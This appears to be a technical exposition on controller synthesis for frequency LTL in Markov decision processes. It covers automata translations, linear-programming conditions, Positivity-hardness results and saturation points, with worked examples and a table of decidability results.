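| every 250th visit | 99.9% | 1 in 250 |
| visits 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 100% | a share that tends to 0 |

The controller in the second row satisfies G≥0.95 (*query* → X *response*), which the paper suggests as a milder alternative, yet it leaves a fifth of its queries unanswered. This is possible because, as before, positions without a query count as successes.

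Here a controller can achieve any frequency below 1, even without memory. A controller that tosses a biased coin at each visit and starts maintenance with probability 1/k has the same long-run shares as the one that counts to k, though its gaps vary at random and have no upper limit. The same approximation works in general. If the accumulating phases stop growing at length N and the reaching phases last R positions on average, the share of good positions is at least about N/(N + R).

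A finite-memory controller can also be checked independently, by using the algorithm for Markov chains to compute its long-run shares and confirm that they meet the relaxed bound. That algorithm doesn't apply to the infinite-memory controller, which produces a chain with infinitely many states, so users have to rely on the proof and on the program that constructed the controller.

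## Controllers for any bound, by a translation into automata

For bounds below 1, a controller has to track how many copies each automaton state holds, not just which states hold copies. Forejt and colleagues found a fragment of frequency LTL for which these numbers never exceed a fixed limit, so a finite automaton can store them. The method for ordinary LTL then works again, with an automaton that also assigns rewards. The fragment excludes only formulas with an "until" inside "always" or inside a frequency operator.

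### What the fragment can express

In the server cluster mentioned earlier, each server first listens for a message that makes it a load balancer or a worker. The requirement for one server has two parts:

(*listening* U *balancer*) → G≥0.99 (*request* → X (*forward* and F *confirmation*))

(*listening* U *worker*) → G≥0.85 (*request* → (X *process* or X X *process*))

A strategy must make both parts true together with probability at least 0.95. If a server never receives a role, both implications hold whatever it does.

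The fragment allows the untils in this formula because they stand outside the frequency operators. The operators next, eventually and always may appear anywhere, as may further frequency operators. The bound can be any fraction, the frequency can be measured by either limit, and the comparison can be "at least" or "more than". The fragment also contains GR(1), a part of LTL that engineers have used to synthesise hardware designs.

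"Eventually" causes no difficulty inside a frequency operator because its truth value at some point stops changing, as with F *answer* earlier, whereas that of *waiting* U *answer* can keep changing forever. For the same reason, the load balancer's requirement is weaker than it looks. It doesn't ensure that each request gets its own confirmation, and one confirmation a year would be enough for all of them.

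A designer can replace an until with a time-limited version. For example, "*answer*, or *waiting* and X (*answer*, or *waiting* and X *answer*)" requires an answer within two steps and waiting until then. Its only temporal operator is X, so it can appear inside a frequency operator, but the formula grows with the time limit.

Forejt and colleagues allow "not" only in front of atomic propositions. They state that this loses no generality, which is true of frequency LTL as a whole but not of the fragment. For example, F (*d* and (*a* U *b*)) is in the fragment, but its negation, G (not *d* or not (*a* U *b*)), is not, because it has an until under "always". This matters to an engineer who wants to know whether every strategy satisfies a requirement, because the usual method is to look for a strategy that makes the negation probable.

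### A master automaton that rewrites the formula

The translation builds a deterministic automaton from several smaller ones. The master automaton has formulas as its states. It starts with the whole requirement and, after each letter, moves to the formula that the rest of the run has to satisfy. To do this, it first splits every temporal operator into a part about the current position and a part about the next:

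| Formula | Rewritten as |
|---|---|
| F ψ | ψ or X F ψ |
| G ψ | ψ and X G ψ |
| φ U ψ | ψ or (φ and X (φ U ψ)) |
| G≥p ψ | X G≥p ψ |

Then it replaces each atomic proposition outside an X by its truth value in the current letter and removes one X from the rest. The last rule in the table drops the current position because a single position can't change a long-run frequency.

For example, the formula "a and X (b U a)" becomes b U a if the first letter contains a, and "false" otherwise. The formula b U a then becomes "true" after a letter with a, stays the same after a letter with only b, and becomes "false" after a letter with neither. For the server formula, the master stays in its initial state while the server is listening without a message. If the next letter contains only *balancer*, the whole requirement reduces to the G≥0.99 formula.

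From then on, the master never changes state, so it can't detect whether the balancer forwards its requests. A finite prefix can show that an F formula is true, but not that G F *confirmation* or a percentage formula is true.

### Counting tokens

For this reason, the translation adds a helper automaton for every subformula that begins with F, G or a frequency operator. (The paper calls the helpers "slave" automata.) The helper for G≥0.9 (a or X b) has to establish how often "a or X b" holds. It places a new token in its start state at every position, and each token checks the formula from that position on:

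- From the start state, a letter with a takes the token to "true", and a letter without a takes it to the state "b", where it waits for one more letter.
- From the state "b", a letter with b takes the token to "true", and any other letter takes it to "false".
- "True" and "false" are ends. A token disappears one step after it reaches an end.

The automaton pays 1 for each token that has just reached "true". The next table traces eight letters.

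| Position | Letter | Token waiting for b | Token started here | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | – | true | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | neither | – | waits | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | b | true | waits | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | a and b | true | true | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | a | – | true | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | neither | – | waits | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | a | false | true | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | b | – | waits | 0 | 6 |

Of the eight tokens, six have reached "true", one has reached "false" and one is still waiting. If the run repeats these eight letters forever, the waiting token also reaches "false", because the next letter contains no b. In the long run, 6/8 of the tokens then reach "true", so the run violates G≥0.9 (a or X b) but would satisfy the same formula with a bound of 0.75.

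The automaton adds some rewards one position late, so after n letters the total differs from the number of successful positions by at most 1. This difference does not affect the long-run average.

The state of this helper is the number of tokens in each place, and only seven combinations can occur. In general, each letter removes one X from a token's formula, so a token whose formula has at most d nested X operators reaches an end after at most d + 1 letters. It never returns to a state it has left, which makes the helper acyclic. The number of tokens that have not yet reached an end is therefore bounded, and the last few letters determine where they all are.

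### Checking assumptions instead of guessing

Some tokens do not end in "true" or "false". For example, if the load balancer receives a request and forwards it at the next position, the token that started at the request is left with F *confirmation*, which no helper can decide by reading a few more letters. The translation treats F *confirmation* as an end, and a separate helper tracks whether confirmations keep coming.

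Whether a token in this end should earn a payment depends on that other helper. Tomita and colleagues, in their 2012 algorithm for systems without chance, would let a nondeterministic automaton guess the answer. Forejt and colleagues need a deterministic automaton, so they let the helpers run without any guess and move the choice into the acceptance condition. The condition contains one case for every set of subformulas that might be true in the long run. Each case treats its set as assumptions and checks them:

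| Assumption | What the helper stores | What the case requires |
|---|---|---|
| F ξ | which states hold tokens | infinitely many tokens reach a good end |
| G ξ | which states hold tokens | only finitely many tokens reach a bad end |
| G≥p ξ | how many tokens each state holds | the average number of tokens reaching a good end is at least p |

An end is good if it follows from the assumptions by propositional logic. "True" is always good, and F *confirmation* is good only in cases that assume it.

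For the load balancer's frequency formula on its own, there are two subformulas and so four cases. Two of them don't assume the frequency formula itself, so they can't establish it. The remaining ones are:

- *With F* confirmation *assumed.* Tokens in "true" and in "F *confirmation*" both earn 1. The average must be at least 0.99, and confirmations must occur infinitely often.
- *Without it.* Only tokens in "true" earn 1, and these all started at positions without a request. The average reaches 0.99 only if requests fill at most 1% of positions.

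A wrong assumption can't cause a wrong verdict, because the case that contains it also requires the assumption's helper to confirm it. The reasoning isn't circular, since each helper relies only on assumptions about parts of its own formula. Leaving out a true assumption can only lower a case's rewards. That case may then reject a run that satisfies the formula, but the case with the right set of assumptions accepts it.

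Each case also requires that, from some position on, the master automaton's formula follows from the assumptions. For "always", the assumptions alone may not be enough. After a letter without a, the master for G (a or X b) is in the state "G (a or X b) and b", and the assumption G (a or X b) implies the first half but not b. However, the helper for the same formula has a token in its state "b". Since the case requires all but finitely many of this helper's tokens to end well, b will hold at the next position. The condition therefore counts the formulas of these tokens as further premises. If such a formula mentions a subformula outside the assumed set, the translation replaces that subformula with "false" before using the formula.

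The master and the helpers, running side by side, form a deterministic generalized Rabin mean-payoff automaton. It accepts a run if the run satisfies at least one case of its acceptance condition. A case can include one set of states that the run may visit only finitely often, several sets that it must visit infinitely often, and bounds on several long-run averages. Forejt and colleagues believed this to be the first translation of a quantitative logic into equivalent deterministic automata.

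### Meeting several averages at once

The algorithm then builds the product with the MDP and searches it for winning end components, case by case, as in the automata method for LTL. Only the test for a winning component changes. With Rabin's condition, a component is winning if it contains a state from the required set. Here the controller must also meet all the averages at once, which the algorithm checks with linear inequalities.

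The network service from the previous section shows how this works, with the requirement

G F *maintenance* and G≥0.95 (*query* → X *response*)

Let x be the long-run share of positions at which the controller waits, and y the share at which it starts maintenance. Half of the waits lead to a query and then a response, so queries and responses each have share x/2. Half of the maintenances lose a query, so quiet maintenance and lost queries each have share y/2. The shares sum to 1, so 2x + 2y = 1. The implication fails only at lost queries, so y/2 may be at most 0.05, and any y from 0 to 0.1 is a solution. At y = 0.1, x is 0.4, and the controller starts maintenance on every fifth visit to the waiting state.

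A requirement that visits recur, such as G F *maintenance*, adds no inequality. The end component only has to contain a suitable state, because the controller can visit it so rarely that the visits don't affect the averages. If the bound rises to 1, the only solution is y = 0, and the controller has to do maintenance less and less often.

Limits superior need more variables. Suppose a server works for customer A or customer B at each position, as the controller chooses, and the requirement is

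Gsup≥0.9 *A* and Gsup≥0.9 *B* and G≥0.05 *A*

No single pair of shares works, because 0.9 + 0.9 is more than 1. But the first two conditions use the limit superior, so A and B can reach 90% at different times. The inequalities therefore contain a separate plan for each limit-superior condition, and every plan must also meet all the limit-inferior conditions. Here one plan gives A 90% and B 10% of positions, and the other reverses the shares. A controller that alternates between them in blocks of rapidly growing length gets close to each plan in turn. In between, its averages are mixtures of the two, so A's share eventually stays above 5%. If the last bound were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the plan for B would have to give B 90% and A 20%, which is impossible.

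In general, let x(i, a) be the share of positions at which plan i uses action a. Every plan has to satisfy four conditions:

1. The shares x(i, a) are not negative and add up to 1.
2. For every state, the share of arrivals equals the share of departures. An action that leads to the state with probability 0.3 contributes 0.3 of its own share to the arrivals.
3. For every limit-inferior condition, the average reward under the plan meets the bound.
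4. For the limit-superior condition that belongs to the plan, the average reward meets the bound.

If these inequalities have a solution, some strategy succeeds with probability 1. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) gives a strategy for each plan. Under it, almost every run uses the actions in the planned shares and visits every state infinitely often. The combined strategy follows the plans in turn, in blocks. In the proof, a block that starts after h steps lasts 2ʰ steps. If the first block starts after one step, the blocks last 2, 8, 2,048 and then 2²⁰⁵⁹ steps, so in practice the strategy would never leave its fourth block. These lengths simplify the proof, but much slower growth is often enough. For the two customers, the earlier pattern, in which each block is nine times as long as the last,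 already makes both limits superior equal to 0.9.

Conversely, suppose some strategy succeeds with positive probability. For each limit-superior condition, a typical successful run has a sequence of moments along which the condition's average approaches its limit superior and the share of every action converges. The limits of these shares are a plan for that condition. They satisfy the condition on arrivals and departures because, by the law of large numbers, each action leads to its possible next states in the right proportions. The average of every limit-inferior condition also converges along this sequence, to a value no lower than its limit inferior. Earlier proofs covered only limits inferior and relied on Fatou's lemma, which doesn't give the required inequality for limits superior.

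So, as with LTL, the best probability of success within an end component is either 1 or 0, and it doesn't depend on the state where the controller enters.

The translation takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula and produces an acceptance condition of exponential size. Analyzing one end component takes polynomial time, so the whole algorithm takes doubly exponential time, the same as for LTL without percentages. For a formula with n subformulas, the master's size is at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the number of Boolean functions of n variables. This bound is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5, although a typical master is much smaller.

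### Why an until breaks the count

If the formula inside the frequency operator is *waiting* U *answer*, a letter with *waiting* and without *answer* leaves it unchanged. The token then stays where it is, so the helper is no longer acyclic. A new token joins it at every position of the wait, so the helper would need infinitely many states to count the tokens. It would also need unbounded rewards, which is the same obstacle that deterministic automata face in systems without chance.

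The translations for ordinary LTL avoid this by not storing the number of tokens. In *From LTL to Deterministic Automata* (2014), by Javier Esparza and Jan Křetínský, an older token absorbs the younger ones it meets, and the automaton stores only the order of the states by the age of their tokens. That is enough to determine whether infinitely many tokens fail, but a percentage depends on how many tokens each remaining token represents.

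The missing number can also affect what the controller should do. Suppose it can end a wait with a quick procedure that fails one time in ten, or with a slow one that always produces an answer but takes 20 positions, all of which count as failures. After a wait of 3 positions, the quick procedure risks 0.3 successes on average, so it is usually better. After 1,000 positions it risks 100 successes, so the slow procedure is better. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* describes the same obstacle in terms of probabilities. For bound 1, the inner formula holds almost surely after every history in an accumulating phase, but for lower bounds different histories may require different probabilities. The paper nevertheless records a strong belief that the full problem is decidable, while Forejt and colleagues expect the extension to all of frequency LTL to be "a major task".

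An until under an ordinary "always" is a smaller problem. The fragment excludes "G (*request* → (*waiting* U *answer*)) and G≥0.9 *up*" only because the translation can't handle the until. An engineer can build a Rabin automaton for the first part with any LTL tool and run it alongside the counting automaton for the second. The combined condition still consists of cases with forbidden sets, recurring sets and averages, so the end-component analysis applies unchanged. This works whenever the until and the percentage are in separate parts of the formula.

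### Software

*Rabinizer 4*, by Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, presents a set of programs that translate LTL into several kinds of deterministic automata. One of them, fltl2dgrma, implements the translation described here for this fragment and also accepts upper bounds. The scheme with a master and helpers comes from an earlier version, Rabinizer 2, in which Křetínský and Ledesma Garza handled the same fragment without percentages.

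The package includes a modified version of PRISM that carries out the rest of the algorithm. Křetínský and colleagues knew of no other implemented procedure for a logic with frequencies. Their experiments cover only the translations of ordinary LTL, so they don't show how large the counting automata become or how long the linear programs take on realistic systems. The Technical University of Munich's *Rabinizer 4* page dates its last update to February 15, 2018.

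Other work combines full LTL, including untils under "always", with simpler frequencies. Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications*, limit how often a controller visits given states in the long run, and use an integer linear program to find a strategy that never randomises. Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues (2023), in *MULTIGAIN 2.0*, add average rewards to such requirements. In one example, a robot on a grid of nine cells must fetch a watering can before it enters either of two burning cells, must spend at least 25% of its time at home, and should otherwise be at the fires as often as possible. It can be at the fires at most 50% of the time. These bounds apply to averages over all runs, whereas frequency LTL bounds the share within each run.

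In these tools, a percentage applies to states, not to formulas such as "a or X b". To use such a formula, a modeller has to add the token counts to the model by hand, whereas the translation by Forejt and colleagues adds them automatically. The running times of MULTIGAIN 2.0 still give some idea of how long large linear programs take to solve. On a laptop processor, queries that combined an LTL formula, two limits on state frequencies and an average reward took up to 81 seconds on a 64 by 64 grid and up to almost 15 minutes on a 128 by 128 grid.

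MULTIGAIN 2.0 also has an option to avoid strategies with infinite memory. The user sets the average number of steps within which the required states must recur, and the tool computes how much the other bounds must be relaxed. If the network service needs maintenance on average once every 1,000 steps, the permitted share of lost queries would have to rise from 0 to 0.05%.

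## Why the general problem is as hard as an open question in number theory

When the bound is below 1, neither of the two algorithms for controllers can handle an "until" inside a frequency operator. In 2015, researchers still hoped to find an algorithm for the whole logic. Piribauer and Baier showed in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) that any such algorithm would also solve the Positivity problem, a question about sequences of whole numbers that has been open for decades.

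### Two questions about sequences

In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed combination of the few terms before it. The Fibonacci sequence is the best-known example, since each of its terms is the sum of the previous two. The order of a sequence is the number of earlier terms that the shortest such rule needs. Take the following sequence of order 2, which starts with 1 and 3:

uₙ₊₂ = 4uₙ₊₁ − 5uₙ

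| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uₙ | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 3 | −73 | −307 | −863 | −1,917 | −3,353 | −3,827 | 1,457 |

The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given sequence has a term equal to zero. The Positivity problem is to decide whether all its terms are at least zero. For this sequence, the answer to the Positivity problem is no, because −73 is a term. The answer to the Skolem problem is also no. After the first term, the remainders on division by 5 alternate between 3 and 2, so no term is a multiple of 5, and therefore no term is zero.

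A program that computes one term after another will eventually find a zero or a negative term if there is one. If there is none, the program never stops, and the difficulty is knowing when to stop it. Remainders can't always show that a sequence has no zero. The Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, … has no zero, yet it contains multiples of every positive whole number. This is because the Fibonacci rule, run backwards, gives a zero just before the first term, and the remainders on division by any number repeat in a cycle that includes this zero.

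According to a theorem by Skolem, Mahler and Lech, the positions of the zeros in a linear recurrence sequence form a finite set together with finitely many regular patterns such as "every third term". But no known proof of the theorem gives a way to compute the finite set.

An algorithm for Positivity would also solve the Skolem problem. If v is a sequence of whole numbers, then v² − 1 is −1 wherever v is zero and at least 0 everywhere else, so v has no zero exactly when v² − 1 is never negative. The sequence v² − 1 is also a linear recurrence sequence, usually of higher order. For instance, the squares of the Fibonacci numbers begin 0, 1, 1, 4, 9, 25, and each term from the fourth on is twice the sum of the previous two, minus the term before those.

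### How much mathematicians know

*A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Skolem problem has been open for nearly a century and quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who called this "faintly outrageous". The known algorithms cover only short recurrences.

| Problem | Orders with a known algorithm | First open order |
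|---|---|---|
| Skolem | up to 4 | 5 |
| Positivity | up to 5 | 6 |
| Positivity, simple sequences only | up to 9 | 10 |

A sequence is simple if its characteristic polynomial, which is x² − 4x + 5 for the example above, has no repeated root. Most sequences are simple, in the sense that a polynomial with random coefficients from a large range rarely has a repeated root. An algorithm for Positivity at order 6 would give new results on how closely fractions can approximate certain transcendental numbers, which number theorists have not been able to obtain by other means. The survey also gives a specific sequence of order 6 for which nobody can currently answer the Skolem question, and one of order 10 for which nobody can answer the Positivity question.

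Several researchers have found algorithms that depend on unproved conjectures. In *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) let H be the largest absolute value among a sequence's order, coefficients and starting values. They call a zero "large" if its index is at least exp(exp(10 H log H)). If there are no large zeros, a program can stop after that many terms. Luca and colleagues prove that large zeros would be extremely sparse. They also show that, at least for large enough H, none exist if the gaps between certain primes are as small as Cramér's conjecture predicts for primes in general, which is at most about (log p)² after a prime p. Even then the algorithm would be useless in practice, as *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) points out. For H = 12, the limit has about 10¹²⁹ digits.

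In September 2026, *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) still described the Skolem problem as open in general. That may have changed, since AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since then, including the Riemann hypothesis in November, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. But the Riemann hypothesis alone is too weak for the argument about large zeros. Cramér showed that it limits the gap after a prime p to about √p · log p. For primes near 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors, that limit is about 40 billion, while Cramér's conjecture gives about 1,700.

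### A decision process that computes a sequence

Piribauer and Baier turn each sequence into an MDP in which the controller's best choices depend on the signs of the terms. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so they first shrink the sequence. Dividing the term uₙ by 1,000ⁿ⁺¹ leaves all signs unchanged and turns the example into a sequence v with

vₙ₊₂ = 0.004 vₙ₊₁ − 0.000005 vₙ

which starts with 0.001 and 0.000003. The MDP for this sequence keeps a score, and a round goes as follows:

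1. The score starts at 0 and goes up by 1. After each increase, the phase ends with probability 1/2, and otherwise the score goes up again. So it ends at 1 with probability 1/2, at 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. The controller chooses between two states, t and s.
3. In t, the controller normally uses an action called "continue". With probability 0.004 the score falls by 1 and the system comes back to t. With probability 0.000005 the score falls by 2 and the system moves to s. Otherwise the round ends in *goal*. From s, the same action works the same way, with t and s exchanged.
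4. In t and s, the controller can also take an exit, which raises the score and then ends the round in *goal* with a small probability and in *fail* otherwise.

If the round ends in *goal*, the controller receives the score as a payoff. If it ends in *fail*, the controller receives nothing.

Let d(w) be the best expected payoff from t with score w, minus the best expected payoff from s with the same score. If "continue" is the best action in both states, the payoffs for reaching *goal* directly are equal and cancel out. What remains is

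d(w) = 0.004 d(w − 1) − 0.000005 d(w − 2)

The second term has a minus sign because a fall by 2 exchanges the two states. So d follows the same rule as the shrunken sequence.

The exits supply the starting values. At score 0, the controller can take an exit that raises the score to 1 and reaches *goal* with probability 1/8 from s and 1/8 + 0.000003 from t. At score −1, another exit also raises the score to 1 and reaches *goal* with probability 1/32 from s and 1/32 + 0.001 from t. At these two scores the exits are better than "continue", which would mostly give 0 or −1. At higher scores "continue" is better, since it gives at least three quarters of the score on average. The next table shows the result.

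| Score w | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term of the original sequence | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 3 | −73 |
| d(w) | 1 · 10⁻³ | 3 · 10⁻⁶ | 7 · 10⁻⁹ | 13 · 10⁻¹² | 17 · 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 · 10⁻¹⁸ | −73 · 10⁻²¹ |

Choosing t is better at scores 1 to 4, and choosing s is better at score 5. In general, always choosing t is optimal exactly if the sequence has no negative term. Piribauer and Baier show that the expected payoff of always choosing t is a fraction that an algorithm can compute in polynomial time. So the Positivity problem becomes whether any strategy has an expected payoff above this fraction. In the example, a round reaches score 5 with probability 1/32, and choosing s at that score adds only about 2 · 10⁻²¹ to the expected payoff.

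### Turning payoffs into a frequency

To get from a single round to a long-run average, Piribauer and Baier let *goal* and *fail* lead back to the start. They adjust the exits so that the expected length of a round is the same whatever the controller does. The strategies that maximise the payoff per round then also maximise the average payoff per position.

A frequency operator counts positions where a formula is true, and it can't subtract. The construction therefore spreads the score over the positions of the round. Each position contributes +1, 0 or −1 and has the label *plus*, *zero* or *minus*. It also adds a coin toss at the end of each round, by splitting *goal* and *fail* into two equally likely copies, one of which has the label *heads*. The formula φ makes the following positions true:

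| Position's label | Round ends in *goal* | Round ends in *fail* |
|---|---|---|
| *plus* | always true | true on *heads* |
| *zero* | true on *heads* | true on *heads* |
| *minus* | never true | true on *heads* |

When a round ends in *goal*, positions with the labels *plus*, *zero* and *minus* are therefore true with probability 1, 1/2 and 0. These are the contributions +1, 0 and −1, halved and shifted up by 1/2. When a round ends in *fail*, every position is true with probability 1/2, which corresponds to a payoff of 0. A round of ten positions with a final score of 3 has 6.5 true positions on average if it ends in *goal* and 5 if it ends in *fail*. The long-run share of true positions is therefore 1/2 plus half the average payoff per position. (The lemma in the paper prints this equation with the two quantities exchanged, but its proof gives this version.)

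In LTL, with *open* as an abbreviation for "neither *goal* nor *fail*", a slightly simplified version of φ is

(*plus* and (*open* U (*goal* or (*fail* and *heads*))))
or (*zero* and (*open* U *heads*))
or (*minus* and (*open* U (*fail* and *heads*)))
or (*fail* and *heads*)

The formula is the same for every sequence. Only the MDP and the bound change.

### The theorem and its limits

For one fixed LTL formula φ, the Positivity problem reduces in polynomial time to deciding, given an MDP and a fraction p, whether the highest probability of G>p φ is 1. The frequency is a limit inferior, and G>p is the only frequency operator in the formula. φ is a Boolean combination of atomic propositions and untils between atomic propositions.

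The construction so far concerns expected shares, but the theorem is about the share on almost every run. To connect them, Piribauer and Baier replace an arbitrary strategy with one that has finite memory. The new strategy copies the old one for a long but fixed number of steps, finishes the current round as well as it can, returns to the start and repeats. Finishing the round and returning take little time compared with the copied steps, so the expected share hardly falls. A finite-memory strategy can also keep the system in a single bottom component, where almost every run has the same share.

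The theorem depends on the strict bound and does not cover formulas with "at least". If p is the share that the controller gets by always choosing t, then G≥p φ holds with probability 1 for every sequence, so the question with "at least" has a trivial answer. Raising p slightly would help only if one knew the smallest amount a negative term could add. In the example, a negative term at index 6 added 10⁻²¹, and a later one would add even less. A general lower limit would probably require a bound on the index of the first negative term, which is the core of the Positivity problem. Of the two 2015 versions of the logic, only the one by Forejt and colleagues has the strict limit-inferior operator that the theorem needs.

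Positivity-hardness is a weaker result than undecidability. It means that an algorithm for frequency LTL on MDPs would also solve the Positivity problem, and therefore the Skolem problem. If Positivity is undecidable, so is controller synthesis for the full logic. But an algorithm for Positivity would not by itself give one for frequency LTL, because the reduction goes in only one direction. Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, also explain that their reductions are not meant as lower bounds on running time, since the known bounds for most of the problems they study are already at least as high as any that would follow from Positivity.

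That paper is the journal version of the 2020 work. It refers to the earlier paper for frequency LTL and applies the same method to other questions about MDPs with positive and negative weights. One is the maximum probability with which a controller can keep a battery, charged and drained along the way, from ever running empty. Another is the probability that a process with a single counter terminates. The paper does not identify any natural problem about finite MDPs with one set of weights and one objective as known to be undecidable, so it remains possible that these problems are undecidable or just very difficult.

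The controller's choices make the problem hard. On a Markov chain, an algorithm can compute the long-run share of φ exactly, as it can for any other formula of the logic. In the MDP, the controller must choose the better of two almost equal options at every possible score, and the second-best strategy differs from the best in only one of these choices. An engineer would hardly care about a difference of 10⁻²¹, so an approximate answer might be enough. Approximation algorithms exist for the payoff in a single round, and Piribauer and Baier suggest looking for similar ones for the other problems, including the frequency version.

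### When the controller can stop counting

Piribauer and Baier also found an algorithm for G>p (a U b), a formula only slightly simpler than φ. It decides whether the formula's highest probability is 1. The algorithm works because all waiting positions need the same outcome, b. The number of waiting positions only goes up during a wait, and beyond a certain number the controller no longer needs to keep track of it.

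This number is the saturation point. In the earlier example, the quick procedure fails one time in ten and the slow one takes 20 extra positions, so 200 is enough. Once more than 200 positions are waiting, the quick procedure loses over 20 successes on average, while the slow one loses at most 20, whatever the rest of the system looks like. Above the saturation point, the strategy always picks the action with the highest chance of success, which depends only on the current state.

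The general bound has the same form. Let δ be the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action lowers the probability of success, and let e bound the expected time that the controller might save by taking such an action. The saturation point K is e/δ, or the number of waiting states plus one if that is larger. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. For each end component, compute K and add a counter to the system that stops at K.
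2. Below K, leave the controller free to choose. From K on, fix the choices that maximise the chance of success, and give each further position its probability of success as a reward.
3. Compute the highest average reward in this larger but finite system, and keep the end components where it exceeds p.
4. Check whether the controller can reach one of these components with probability 1.

The running time is polynomial in K but exponential in the number of digits in the input, because a probability with many digits can make δ extremely small and K correspondingly large.

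For the fixed formula φ, there is no score beyond which a single choice remains best. Positions labelled *plus* need the round to end in *goal*, and positions labelled *minus* need it to end in *fail*. The controller's best choice therefore depends on how many more there are of one kind than of the other, and this difference can go down as well as up. In the example, t is the better choice for scores 1 to 4, s for scores 5 to 10, and t again for scores 11 to 17. The signs of the sequence keep changing forever and never settle into an exactly repeating pattern.

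### Long-run probability

The saturation point for "until" comes from the 2019 work by Baier, Bertrand, Piribauer and Sankur, who used it to optimise a slightly different quantity, the long-run probability of a formula. At each position i of a run, take the probability that φ holds from there on, given everything that has happened so far and the controller's strategy. The long-run probability on this run is

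lim inf (n → ∞) of (1/n) · (sum over i < n of the probability of φ at position i)

and the long-run probability under the strategy is the expected value of this number over all runs. Where a frequency counts each position as 1 or 0 depending on what actually happens later, the long-run probability uses the chance of success as it stands at that moment. Baier and colleagues introduced it to describe how likely a property is when a system is in equilibrium, for example the chance that a server which has been running for a long time will answer the next request.

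With finite memory, the two quantities have the same expected value, and Piribauer and Baier use this in their proof. They can differ when the controller has infinite memory. Suppose it repeatedly waits and then presses a button, which brings an answer or a timeout with probability 1/2 each. Each wait is nine times as long as the one before, and the formula is *waiting* U *answer*. At every waiting position the probability of an answer is 1/2, so the long-run probability is 1/2. But a single press decides whether the formula holds throughout the wait before it, and that wait makes up about 8/9 of the run so far. Almost every run contains arbitrarily long streaks of timeouts, after which the share of positions satisfying the formula is close to 0, and arbitrarily long streaks of answers, after which it is close to 1. The limit inferior of the frequency is therefore 0 on almost every run, so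 almost every run violates G≥p for every p above 0.

The boundary between easy and hard cases is similar for long-run probabilities. Baier and colleagues gave an algorithm for a U b and proved that the problem is NP-hard, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely. Piribauer and Baier proved Positivity-hardness for properties that a small automaton can confirm after finitely many steps, and φ is such a property.

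### Which problems are decidable

The next table lists the main results. For systems without chance, the problem is model checking unless noted otherwise. For Markov chains and MDPs, it is to compute or compare the probability of the formula. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* notes that the frequency-until logic is also undecidable for systems with chance.

| Logic or formula | System | Result | Source |
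|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | all finite systems, with or without chance | decidable | standard |
| Frequency LTL | without chance | decidable | Tomita and colleagues, 2012 |
| Frequency LTL | Markov chain | decidable, at the same cost as LTL | *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* |
| Frequency LTL with all bounds 1 and "not" only before atomic propositions | MDP | decidable, at the same cost as LTL | *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* |
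| Frequency LTL without "until" inside "always" or a frequency operator | MDP | decidable in doubly exponential time | Forejt and colleagues, 2015 |
| G>p (a U b) with probability 1 | MDP | decidable in exponential time | Piribauer and Baier, 2020 |
| G>p φ with probability 1, for the fixed φ above | MDP | Positivity-hard, decidability open | Piribauer and Baier, 2020 |
| Conditional frequency of state properties | Markov chain | algorithm for a single operator | Tomita and colleagues, 2011 |
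| Frequency-until logic | without chance | undecidable | Bollig and colleagues, 2012 and 2020 |
| Frequency-until logic | Markov chain, MDP | undecidable | *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* |
| Frequency-until logic | flat, without chance | decidable | Decker and colleagues, 2017 |
| Frequency-until, never negated or under "always" | none (satisfiability) | decidable | Bollig and colleagues, 2012 |
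| F, G and past majority | none (satisfiability over finite words) | undecidable | Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020 |
| Counting LTL with fixed limits and no subtraction | without chance | decidable | Laroussinie and colleagues, 2010 |

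## Share of time, share of runs and expected share

The requirement that a system be good 90% of the time has at least three readings:

- *Share of time.* Almost every run is good at 90% or more of its positions in the long run.
- *Share of runs.* At least 90% of runs are good at every position.
- *Expected share.* The long-run share of good positions, averaged over all runs, is at least 90%.

The frequency-globally operator measures the share of time within a run, while the probability threshold in controller synthesis applies to the share of runs. Much of the theory of long-run averages and most software for it use the expected share instead.

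Two small systems show the difference. System A starts in a good state. With probability 0.9 it then enters a loop that is always good, and with probability 0.1 one that is always bad, and it stays in that loop forever. System B cycles forever through ten states, nine good and one bad.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a run is good at 90% of its positions or more | 0.9 | 1 |
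| Probability that a run is good at every position | 0.9 | 0 |
| Expected share of good positions | 0.9 | 0.9 |

System A meets the share-of-runs requirement but not the share-of-time requirement, and system B does the opposite. Both meet the expected-share requirement.

Suppose a company operates 1,000 copies of each system, and the copies of B start at random points in their cycle. At any later moment, about 100 copies of each are bad, so the company has to watch individual copies to tell the two fleets apart. About 100 copies of A are permanently bad, and the company can replace them because the rest stay good. Every copy of B is bad at every tenth position, so replacing particular copies doesn't help.

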